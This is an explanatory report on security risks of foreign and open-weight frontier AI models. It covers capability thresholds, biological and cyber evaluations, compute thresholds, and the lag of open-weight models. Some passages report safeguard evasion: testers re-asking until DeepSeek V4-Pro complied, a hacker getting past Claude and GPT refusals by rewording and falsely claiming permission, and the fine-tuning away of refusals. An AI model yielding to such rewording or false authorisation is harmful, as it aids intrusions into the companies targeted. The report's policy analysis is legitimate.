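# Security Risks from Foreign Frontier AI and the Case For and Against Releasing Frontier Models as Open Weights

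## What happens when a frontier model's weights are published?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. Its developer can keep it on company servers and sell access, as Anthropic does with Claude and OpenAI with its GPT models, or publish it online as a file that anyone can copy. These models have led to two political disputes. One is over how much danger a country faces when foreign developers, above all those in China, approach the capability of the best systems. The other is over whether anyone should publish a model that capable.

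People often treat foreign AI and open weights as a single issue because the strongest downloadable models now come from China. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, 93 days behind the closed frontier on 3 December 2026, and Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, 177 days behind. But this overlap is recent and may not last, since Chinese firms can keep their models closed and American firms can publish their weights. Each case raises different concerns.

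### What is in the file

The developer publishes mostly a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters. A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a row of numbers. It passes these rows through a stack of layers, where the computer multiplies them by the weights and adds up the results. The last layer produces a probability for every token that might follow. The software picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the calculation. Kimi K3, which Moonshot published in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights in 93 layers and a vocabulary of about 160,000 tokens, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the description that accompanies the download. The program that does the multiplying is short by comparison, and nearly everything the model can do depends on the weights.

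Training sets the model's weights, which start out random. The computer runs the model over a passage, compares the predicted probabilities with the token that came next, works out which way a small change to each weight would reduce the error, and makes all the changes at once. After training on trillions of tokens, the model can write grammatical prose and working code. A later stage uses reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and further adjustments to the weights make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Running the finished model, known as inference, does not change the weights.

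Fine-tuning means training finished weights further on new data. The computation is the same as in the original training, but the weights already contain most of the ability, so a useful change can cost a small fraction as much. Moonshot AI made K3.1 Pro this way. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes giving K3 a much larger round of reinforcement learning across hundreds of kinds of task, which raised the model's score on an in-house test of long coding jobs from 55.95% to 61.2%.

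That was an expensive effort by a well-equipped developer. Outsiders usually want something narrower, such as a model adapted to one company's software, and the tools for making one are free. When Meta published Muse Spark Open in October 2026, it added support for reinforcement learning and for supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on worked examples (PyTorch, *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights*, 2026). A model's refusals of dangerous requests also come from training and are encoded in the same weights, so fine-tuning can change them too.

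### What a developer controls through a service

A developer that keeps a model's weights private keeps control of the model after release. Users send text to the company's servers and get text back, either in an app or through an API, an interface that lets other software do the same. The company can log every request, screen requests and answers with separate filters, close accounts, block access from a country, and change or withdraw the model at any time. *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026), a commentary from the Washington think tank Brookings, supports open models but acknowledges that this full control gives closed developers a strong reason to invest in guardrails.

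Moonshot offered Kimi K3 only through its own platform from 16 July 2026 until it released the weights on 27 July. Anyone with the considerable computing resources required could then run the model without dealing with Moonshot, as the blog Interconnected noted.

Most people will still use a model whose weights are published through a company's service. On the day K3 was released, Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, counted seven companies offering it through OpenRouter, a marketplace for models. Most of them charged Moonshot's own price of $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million written. Millward (2026), in *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity*, reported that Amazon sells access to Ergo on its cloud while also letting customers download it. But each host now decides what to log and what to block, subject to any agreement with the developer, and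 a user who dislikes every host's rules can run a private copy without any.

### Open weights, open source and the licence

An open-weight release includes less than an open-source one, though people often confuse the two terms. In *Open Language Models*, a guest lecture at Harvard, Lambert (2026), who helped build the OLMo models, reserves "open source" for releases that include the training data and code along with the weights. OLMo meets that standard, but Kimi, DeepSeek and Meta's Llama do not. Nvidia has published much, but not all, of the training data for its Nemotron models, so they fall in between. With the weights alone, an outsider who wants to check a model can run, probe and alter it, but cannot repeat the training or read the data used in it.

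Very few prominent releases are fully open source. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable releases and found none with the account of training data required by the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition. Official usage is looser. The Beijing government's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* (2026) calls Moonshot's K3 open source, but it is dated 18 July, nine days before anyone outside the company could download the model. Moonshot itself uses the term "open-weight", and Willison credits the company for that.

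Published weights come with a licence, a contract governing their use. Permissive licences let anyone use, modify, sell and pass on the model as long as they keep the copyright notice. Lambert lists the MIT licence for DeepSeek's models and for GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, and Apache 2.0 for Alibaba's Qwen and OpenAI's gpt-oss. Custom licences add conditions, such as requiring a brand name on derived products, forbidding certain uses, or requiring a separate agreement for companies above some level of revenue.

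K3's custom licence lets anyone use, copy, modify, distribute and sell the model free of charge, but sets conditions for large companies. The main one applies to "Model as a Service" businesses, which give outsiders direct access to a language model to query or fine-tune. If such a firm and its affiliates together have revenue above $20 million over any twelve months, the firm needs a separate agreement with Moonshot AI before using K3 for any commercial purpose. Interconnected calls this threshold "comically low" because it counts the whole group's revenue, not just revenue from K3, so almost every cloud platform that resells models already exceeds it. A product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, must display the name "Kimi K3". Neither condition applies to internal use, or to use through Moonshot's own products and certified partners.

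These terms are commercial and do very little for security. Both a bank and a foreign intelligence service can run K3 internally for free. The only restriction on purpose is that use must comply with applicable law, which will not deter someone planning a break-in. It is uncertain how enforceable custom licences are even against respectable companies, since courts have yet to test much of their content, as Lambert points out.

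### Who can run 2.8 trillion weights

K3 would fill 5.6 terabytes at two bytes per weight, a common precision. Moonshot trained it to work with most of its weights rounded to four bits, a quarter of the two-byte size, so the download is 1.56 terabytes. That would fit on a cheap hard drive, but running the model is difficult because the processors need all of it in fast memory at once.

K3 is a "mixture of experts" model. Its layers contain 896 sub-networks, but it uses only 16 of them for any given token, so about 104 billion weights take part in each step. This greatly reduces the arithmetic needed to run the model but not the memory, because the next token may use a different 16.

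The hardware needed depends on what the owner wants to do. The chipmaker AMD got K3 working on a single server with eight of its MI355X processors, in a set-up meant to start the model, not to run it at full speed. vLLM is a widely used program for running models, and the standard configuration in its guide, *Kimi K3* (2026), uses two servers of Nvidia H200 chips. Moonshot recommends 64 or more processors for a service with many simultaneous users, according to the hosting company Northflank (2026), and has published no minimum. Fine-tuning the whole model takes more memory than running it, because the computer must store the corrections as well as the weights. Engineers often avoid this by training a small add-on and leaving the original weights unchanged.

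A hobbyist cannot run K3 at a useful speed at home, but a university, a mid-sized company or a government agency can run it on its own machines, and a well-funded criminal group probably can too. Anyone else can rent machines by the hour. That leaves one point of control, because the cloud company may know who its customer is.

Smaller models need far less hardware. Downloadable models range from under a billion weights to nearly three trillion, according to Gillin's *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI* (2026). Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) advertises a model of 816 billion weights that runs on Apple's Mac Studio desktop computers. The hardware also does not have to be American. When the K3.1 Pro weights came out, Huawei announced support for running them on its own Ascend systems, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI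 releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026).

### Why publication cannot be undone

A developer that regrets a release can delete the download page but not the copies other people have already made. These are ordinary files, identical to the original, and a licence like K3's lets their owners pass them on to anyone. A copy also runs without any connection to the developer, so the developer cannot switch it off. Google's terms for its early Gemma models reserve a right to restrict use remotely, but Google has no technical means of enforcing that right against a copy on someone else's disconnected machine.

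In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of LLaMA only to researchers who applied for them. Within about a week, someone had posted the files to a file-sharing network, and they have circulated ever since. Closed weights can also be leaked or stolen, though a developer can at least try to prevent that.

Updates do not solve the problem either. Users install security fixes for ordinary software because the flaws threaten them. With a model, the danger may be what its user can do to other people, and that user has good reason to keep the old version. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot removed hacking material from K3.1 Pro's training data before releasing the weights. Whatever effect this had on the new model, it did not change the copies of K3 that people had been downloading since July.

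Developers therefore have to take their own precautions before publishing the weights. According to Chen (2026), in *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions*, Meta first gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training and checked it against its internal risk thresholds. If the tests miss a problem, the developer can't fix it in copies that others have already downloaded.

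### From LLaMA to Ergo

The balance between countries has shifted quickly. In Lambert's timeline of key open-weight models, Meta's Llama family accounts for four of the eight entries for 2023 and 2024. Nine of the ten entries from January 2025 to August 2026 are Chinese, and the other is OpenAI's gpt-oss. American companies came back in the autumn of 2026, first Meta and then Amazon (2026). Amazon's Ergo has 1.1 trillion weights and is the first open-weight model the company developed itself, according to Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026).

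| Weights available | Model | Developer | Note |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | LLaMA | Meta (US) | For approved researchers, then leaked |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek (China) | MIT licence |
| August 2025 | gpt-oss | OpenAI (US) | Apache 2.0 licence |
| June 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Z.ai (China) | MIT licence |
| 27 July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI (China) | 2.8 trillion weights, custom licence |
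| 15 October 2026 | Muse Spark Open | Meta (US) | 816 billion weights, custom licence |
| Early November 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI (China) | K3 with further training |
| 1 December 2026 | Ergo | Amazon (US) | 1.1 trillion weights |

K3 also shows why nationality and openness need separate treatment. For eleven days in July, Americans could use K3 only by sending their questions to a service provided, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi Terms of Services* (2026), by a Beijing company and its affiliates. After 27 July, they could run it on a computer in the United States without sending Moonshot anything. K3 was still a Chinese model, but publication had removed the worry about where the data go and added a worry about who else had the weights. The table below takes the American point of view. From the Chinese point of view the rows would be swapped, and for most other countries nearly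 every frontier model is foreign.

| | Closed | Open-weight |
|---|---|---|
| **Domestic** | Claude (Anthropic). A handful of companies gain too much power over a technology that outsiders cannot inspect. | Ergo (Amazon). Criminals and rival states get the same file as everyone else. |
| **Foreign** | Kimi K3 from 16 to 27 July 2026 (Moonshot AI). Users' data go to a company under another government, which can also cut off access. | Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot AI). No domestic authority has a say before release, and the file may contain hidden flaws. |

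## Which capabilities would make a model a national security risk?

The security risk from a model depends on what it can do. A hostile state could gain far more from a model that breaks into power companies' networks without help than from one that summarises contracts. Developers try to define in advance where the danger begins by setting capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which they promise stronger precautions. Most of these thresholds concern uplift, meaning how much more a person can do with the model than with the tools they already had.

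AI developers' lists of dangerous capabilities focus on help with biological and chemical weapons, autonomous cyberattack, and the automation of AI research. The table below condenses the wording in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July; Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April; and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025. OpenAI began rewriting its framework in August 2026, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026).

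| | Anthropic | Google | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Biological and chemical weapons** | Lower level: significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use weapons that could do catastrophic damage. Upper level: replaces the scarce specialists needed to develop new ones. | Gives actors with low to medium resources enough uplift to add expected harm "at severe scale". Also covers radiological and nuclear weapons. | High: meaningful help for novices with known threats. Critical: helps an expert create a dangerous new threat, or does the whole job without people. |
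| **Cyberattack** | No threshold. | Enough uplift with high-impact attacks to add expected harm at severe scale. | Critical: finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended systems unaided, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal. |
| **AI research** | Could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at competitive cost, or AI progress doubles in speed because of automation. | Lower level: AI progress has sped up substantially. Upper level: can do the work of any Google team improving AI, at similar cost. | High: as useful as giving every researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. |

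OpenAI's cyber threshold describes actions an evaluator can observe, while Google's depends on an estimate of added harm, which no single test can provide. Two companies could therefore reasonably disagree about whether the same model had crossed the threshold.

### Biological and chemical weapons

Facts about pathogens are easy to find. Growing and handling pathogens is harder, and much of the skill is tacit, meaning that people learn it in the lab and seldom write it down. OpenAI therefore suspects that laboratory technique is one of the main obstacles for a novice. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model released on 3 September, gives results from four tests of laboratory technique.

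| Test | Questions | Expert score used as threshold | GPT-6 Astra | Counting refusals as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 322 | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published protocols | 108 | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge, multiple choice | 60 | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 156 | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Astra declines many of these questions, which hides what it knows, so the last column gives an upper bound in which OpenAI counts every refusal as a correct answer. That choice determines whether Astra passes the tacit knowledge test. Counted this way, Astra passes three of the four tests. OpenAI treats it as High "precautionarily", but concedes that two of those three tests may now be too easy to be informative.

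Uplift studies, which compare people with and without access to a model, have given less clear results than these exams of the models themselves. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, had non-experts write a laboratory protocol for viral recovery, the step of producing live virus from genetic material. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* reports that those using frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol compared with a group using only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). This doesn't mean they were 4.7 times as likely to succeed. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, for example, the same odds ratio would mean that about 54% of the AI group had.

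Anthropic ran a similar comparison before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Participants drafting a plan to acquire a biological weapon scored 63% on average with the model and 25% with the internet alone.

It is unclear whether language models help novices carry out a plan in the laboratory. In the summer of 2025, the research group Active Site randomly assigned 153 novices to use either language models or only the internet for laboratory tasks that together resemble building a virus. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports that 5.2% of the AI group and 6.6% of the internet group completed the core sequence of tasks. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. Pooling the tasks gave the AI group an estimated 1.4-fold advantage, but the uncertainty interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so there may be no true effect.

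These results are compatible if models help beginners more with planning than with hands-on laboratory work. The laboratory trial is the more realistic test, so it deserves more weight as evidence of what novices can do. But so few people finished in either group that it could easily have missed a modest effect, and its participants used models that are now more than a year old. It also has little bearing on how much models would help a small team that already includes a trained biologist.

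Anthropic applied its stronger protections to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and OpenAI first used its High rating for biology in July 2025, for ChatGPT agent. Neither company had shown that a novice could now build a weapon, but each had found that it could no longer rule this out. Acting on that uncertainty is sensible for a company that can respond by adding filters, but it means that the date when a model is said to cross the line depends as much on the developer's confidence as on the model.

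The higher level, which covers new weapons, is even harder to test because nobody can ethically run the experiment, so OpenAI uses harmless stand-ins. In one, the model predicts how well variants of a virus shell used in gene therapy will assemble. Astra's predictions had a correlation of 0.528 with the laboratory results, below the threshold of 0.600. It also fell short on three new tests. OpenAI consulted 14 outside experts on where to set the thresholds for those tests and admits that setting them is difficult. GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, kept the High rating, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026).

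### Autonomous cyberattack

Cyber ability is easier to measure, since testers can check whether the model broke into the target. AISI uses narrow tasks, which each require one skill, such as finding a flaw in a program. It also uses cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where the model has to carry out a whole attack step by step.

In April 2026 two closed models did far better on both than any earlier model. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April, succeeded on 73% of expert-level narrow tasks, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*; a year earlier no model had completed any. It was also the first model to finish "The Last Ones", a range of 32 steps from reconnaissance to full control of a company network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. It finished in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on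 average, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then finished the same range in 2 of 10 attempts, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, though AISI later gave the count as 3.

A newer version of Mythos Preview soon raised the model's figure to 6 of 10. It also completed AISI's other range, "Cooling Tower", which no model had solved before. The new version kept the same name, so evaluators who test a model only at launch could miss such improvements.

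AISI also tracks the length of task, measured in human working time, that models can complete with 80% reliability. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, which is less than threefold growth in a year. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, which is nearly sixfold growth. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 exceeded both trends, and AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* leaves open whether they were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend. The test suite can't show which, because it has only six tasks of eight hours or more and Mythos Preview solved all six every time.

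Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) describes how Anthropic responded to Mythos with an initiative of more than $100 million to secure critical software, and how sceptics who suspected exaggeration replied that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos across a range of benchmarks. That is a fair reason not to treat Mythos as unique, but it doesn't cast doubt on the jump in capabilities, since it means a second company had reached the same level within weeks. The better reason for caution is that AISI's ranges had no defenders and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. AISI concludes only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access.

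Anthropic's policy has no cyber threshold, even though one of the company's most conspicuous precautions of 2026 was a response to cyber risk. OpenAI has one, and in February it treated a model as High in cybersecurity for the first time. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out the Critical level for its forthcoming model, Astra. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra was the company's first model rated Critical.

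The evidence came partly from benchmarks. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which asks a model to turn known flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. But Astra had probably seen some of those flaws in training. In one case it failed to exploit the assigned flaw and instead exploited a different one it recalled. OpenAI therefore tested it on 20 flaws disclosed after its training data ended. Astra did much better than its predecessor on these too, and in the process used two "zero-days", flaws the software's makers did not yet know about.

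The strongest evidence is a pair of supervised trials in which experts gave Astra a goal and the source code but no ideas for how to attack. In the first, Astra developed a working attack on a widely used browser after 29 hours. The experts then noticed that this build lacked some of the usual protections, so they had Astra attack the official release, and it succeeded after 12 more hours. In the second trial, Astra gained full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

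It is debatable whether this amounts to the "many" hardened systems that the threshold requires. In its own tests before release, the security company Irregular found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges based on real software and hardware, while its predecessor solved 34. However, Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. OpenAI still gave Astra the rating, which was the cautious choice.

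In November, AI developers reported an ability that fits none of these definitions well, which is finding weaknesses in cryptography. On November 30, Anthropic published four papers of results that an internal Claude model had found on lattice cryptography, a family of codes meant to withstand quantum computers. One paper contains a much faster quantum attack on certain lattice problems. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (2026) found in *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* that the attack does not break the current US standards, but the group expects it to improve. Earlier that month, Google DeepMind had announced two weaknesses in old 1024-bit RSA encryption, found by AI agents working with human experts.

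The cyber thresholds cover flaws in particular programs, which the maker can patch. A flaw in the mathematics affects every product that relies on it, and replacing a standard takes years. Controlling access to the model doesn't help once the result is published, because anyone can then use it. The closest match in the three frameworks is Anthropic's threshold for automated research, which lists weapons and energy among its fields. For now, though, Anthropic tests only for research on AI.

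### Automating AI research

AI research is on the lists because a model that does the work of a top laboratory could help its owner reach every other dangerous ability sooner. Google recommends tighter protection of the weights for this capability than for biology or cyber. It recommends level 4 on a scale from the think tank RAND for models that could fully automate AI research, and slightly more than level 2 for models that reach the lower biological and cyber thresholds.

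This would mainly benefit those with a lot of computing power, since experiments on new models still need chips. The threshold is therefore more relevant to rival states than to terrorists. Google adds that any acceleration will probably come from models built into a company's tools and routines, so a thief with only the weights would get only part of the benefit.

Anthropic has had trouble defining its threshold precisely and revised the wording in April and July 2026. A model crosses the threshold if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles, or is expected to, and the doubling plausibly owes much to automation. Doubling the pace means making two years' progress in one. For example, if computing power and the efficiency of training methods each normally triple in a year, the combined gain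 is ninefold, and the doubled pace would be 81-fold (9 × 9) in a year. Making researchers twice as productive would not be enough, because twice the effort does not usually produce twice the progress.

The judgements changed quickly during 2026. In February Anthropic (2026) decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold then in force, but acknowledged that ruling out a crossing was becoming harder and more subjective. In September OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra below High. One test used 41 real bugs from OpenAI's experiments, each of which had taken experienced researchers hours or days to fix. Astra solved 78%, which was still below the threshold. Ten weeks later EconoTimes reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached High. On 10 November Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met its own threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future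 models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

### Counting computation instead

Capability tests are slow, disputed and possible only once a model exists. Lawmakers wanted a measure that companies could check beforehand, so they chose the number of arithmetic operations used in training. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. California's SB 53 applies to models above 10^26, counting later fine-tuning. The laws use these thresholds to decide which developers have duties. Much of what they require resembles the companies' own frameworks, which GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* credits as a foundation for both laws.

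As a rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per active weight per token. A model with Kimi K3's 104 billion active weights would therefore pass the European compute threshold after roughly 16 trillion tokens and the Californian one after roughly 160 trillion. Moonshot trained its earlier Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens. If it trained K3 on three times as many, K3 would be well over the European threshold and, unless reinforcement learning added a great deal of compute, far below the Californian one.

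Fixed compute thresholds also become outdated as training methods improve. Suppose that better methods cut the computation needed for a given ability to a third each year. An ability that took 10^26 operations would take about 1.1 × 10^25 after two years, and would fall below the European threshold as well by the third. Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, makes the problem worse. The student acquires some of the teacher's ability, but a count of the student's own training computation leaves out most of the computation used to train the teacher.

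More computation can also make a model more capable after training, when it is being used. AISI found that Mythos Preview kept improving on the ranges up to the limit of 100 million tokens per attempt, and expects it would have improved further with a higher limit. Two users with the same weights can therefore have quite different abilities, depending on how much computation each can use.

*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that some of the ten most downloaded text models were about 400 times larger than others, and that much larger models are often more capable. Compute is still a reasonable guide to which models to test first. But a compute threshold may miss some dangerous models, most likely efficient, distilled ones, which are also the easiest to run privately.

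### What Chinese frameworks list

China's early binding rules on generative AI, issued in 2023, deal mainly with content control, intellectual property and users' rights, as Özcan and colleagues note, and much less with testing for dangerous abilities.

Later Chinese documents come closer to the Western lists. The second version of the *AI Safety Governance Framework*, which a national standards committee issued in September 2025, names the spread of knowledge about nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons, the use of AI in cyberattacks, and the loss of human control. The *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, which the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI published in July 2025, covers cyber offence, biological threats, mass persuasion and loss of control. It sets "red lines" that a model must not cross and "yellow lines" that serve as early warnings. When the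 laboratory tested recent Chinese and Western models, it found that none had crossed a red line, but for most of them it could not rule out that they had crossed a yellow line in biology and chemistry.

So Chinese and American experts largely agree on what to worry about. But the two Chinese frameworks are non-binding guidance, so a developer such as Moonshot can publish a model without passing the tests in either.

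### Thresholds for a model nobody supervises

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI wrote their thresholds mainly for models that they would run themselves. When a model crosses one, the company usually adds safeguards and continues. OpenAI rated Astra Critical on 1 September and released it two days later because it judged that its protections had reduced the risk enough. The model refused 91.5% of a set of disguised hacking requests, up from 59% for its predecessor. Only approved users could use its most advanced cyber abilities, and automated monitors could stop a task midway. According to Constantin, the new monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead.

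Of these protections, only the trained refusals would remain in a model's published weights, and they can be weak even before anyone fine-tunes them away. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that when DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some hacking tasks, the testers simply asked again a few times. A "Critical, but acceptable" verdict on a closed model therefore cannot carry over to an open model of equal ability.

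The frameworks only partly deal with this. Anthropic wants developers to show that the theft of a model's weights would not make catastrophe significantly more likely, and publishing the weights gives anyone the same file a thief would get. Google acknowledges the problem but permits open release when it judges that the benefits outweigh the risks, and it sets no lower threshold for such releases.

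Tom Uren, who writes a cybersecurity newsletter, suggests that the safeguards on closed models may do so little that losing them hardly matters. His article *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (2026) describes an unskilled hacker who used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to break into at least 14 companies. In more than 1,000 sessions, the two models flagged ten requests in total, and the hacker got past each refusal by rewording the request and claiming to have permission. The case shows how hard it is to tell a criminal from a hired tester. But it involved older models, and their developers could still respond afterwards, which would not have been possible with downloaded copies.

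The objection defeats the verdicts but not the measurements, because how well a model can find flaws or correct a failed experiment depends on its weights, whoever runs them. For an open release, the measurement has to reflect what a determined user could do with the model after training away its refusals, adding better tools and letting it use a large number of tokens. OpenAI already does part of this when it tests "helpful-only" versions of its models, which are trained not to refuse, for the highest level of biological capability.

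A developer planning to publish a model's weights would also have to reconsider whether to publish at all at the threshold where a closed developer would add filters and continue. This difference matters most in biology. Google gives the difficulty of building defences against some biological and chemical threats as one reason for its security levels, while in cyber it expects automated defence to reduce some of the harm. Software makers who learn of a flaw in time can patch it within days, but a vaccine takes months at best.

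## How far behind are Chinese and open-weight models?

When a closed model gains a dangerous ability, governments want to know how soon anyone will be able to download a model with the same ability. Analysts usually answer with a lag, the time between a closed model reaching some level of capability and an open-weight or foreign model matching it. At the start of December 2026, the best open-weight model was about three months behind on general ability. Most estimates of the lag in hacking ability fall between four and seven months. The estimates differ because analysts use different tests and measure the lag in different ways.

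### How to compute a lag

Raschka starts from the scores that the testing company Artificial Analysis gives to old and new models on a common scale. An open-weight model's lag is the number of days from the first day a publicly available closed model had an equal or higher score to the day the open-weight model's weights became public.

Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 337. Claude Fable 5.1 reached that level on 1 September 2026, so the lag was 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November. By 3 December it was 93 days. The lag grows by one day every day until somebody publishes a better open-weight model, and then it drops.

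A lag measured at release will therefore be shorter than the average lag over time. Suppose open-weight developers release a model every 100 days, and each one matches the closed frontier of 64 days earlier. The lag would grow from 64 days at each release to 164 days just before the next, averaging 114. A report could accurately give the lag as about two months at release or nearly four months on average.

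Raschka's other figures for the lag at release show no steady trend. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind in July 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in January 2025, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in July 2026. Amazon's Ergo was 175 days behind on 1 December.

All of these figures give the age of the closed models that an open-weight model can already match. People who defend computer networks would rather know when an open-weight model will match the current best closed model, which on 3 December was Claude Fable 5.2, with a score of 368. Nobody can measure its lead in days until an open-weight model also scores 368, and the wait could be much longer or shorter than 93 days.

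### General capability

The research group Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model then available and found the most recent day when the frontier model was not significantly better. On average, open-weight models lagged by four months and scored 8 points lower, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

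The result depends heavily on how Epoch defines "significantly". Index scores are uncertain, so Epoch recalculates them many times on random resamples of the benchmark results. It counts an open-weight model as having caught up with an older frontier model if the open-weight model scores higher in at least 5% of the resamples.

That rule is generous to open-weight models. Kimi K2.6 (April 2026) scores 151.6, between GPT-5 (150.0, August 2025) and Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, November 2025). But the uncertainty interval around its score runs from 148.4 to 159.3, so under the rule it can count as matching models that score higher. When Epoch requires the open-weight model to have the higher score, the average lag rises from four months to six.

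Epoch's previous study, which covered January 2023 to October 2025, found an average lag of three months and a difference of about 7 points. The increase from three months to four is smaller than the effect of changing the rule, so it is weak evidence that the gap has widened.

*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) objects to drawing one trend line through all these years, because developers train towards popular benchmarks until scores approach the maximum, and then everyone moves on to new ones. The article therefore divides the history of language models into three eras (early scaling, reasoning and agents) and uses different tests for each. At the start of an era, a closed developer finds something new and jumps ahead, and the others work out how to copy it. Open-weight models took about half as long in each era as in the previous one to match the era's first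 closed model.

This result is compatible with Epoch's. Cloutier and colleagues measure how long open-weight models take to reach a fixed milestone, by which time the closed developers have improved their own models. The time needed to reach each milestone can therefore shrink while the distance to the leader stays much the same. Three eras also allow only two comparisons that could show a halving, and Cloutier and colleagues say they chose the benchmarks partly by personal taste.

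### CAISI's rating scale

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) compares models by country. In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out on 16 June. It was similar in overall ability to GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. On cyber tasks, it was similar to Claude Opus 4.6, which was then a little over four months old.

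CAISI gets its ratings from item response theory, a method that psychologists developed for exams. If many students answer many questions, a statistician can estimate how able each student is and how hard each question is at the same time. CAISI treats models as the students. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the model succeeds with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

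A model whose ability (θ) equals a task's difficulty (δ) succeeds half the time. CAISI finds the values of θ and δ that best fit the results. It uses 15 benchmarks and 35 models for the overall rating and does a separate fit for cyber.

On the published charts, a model with a 400-point lead has ten times the odds of solving a task, where odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. If a model solves half of a set of equally hard tasks, its odds are 1. A model 200 points behind it has odds of 1 / 10^(200/400), or about 0.316, so it would solve about 24% of the tasks (0.316 / 1.316). A model 400 points behind would solve about 9%.

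The same gap looks much smaller on easy tests. If the leader solves 90% of the tasks, the model 200 points behind solves about 74%. If the leader solves 99%, the other solves about 97%. This is why school mathematics no longer says much about who is ahead, as some of CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 and three American models show:

| Benchmark (scores in %) | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
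|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (attacks on a browser engine) | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| CTF Archive (hacking puzzles) | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software faults) | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| OTIS AIME 2025 (school mathematics contest) | 98.6 | 97.1 | 100.0 | 99.5 |

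On ExploitBench, GLM-5.2 scored little more than half as much as Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5, although it appears to have caught up if you look only at the last two rows.

### Cyber capability

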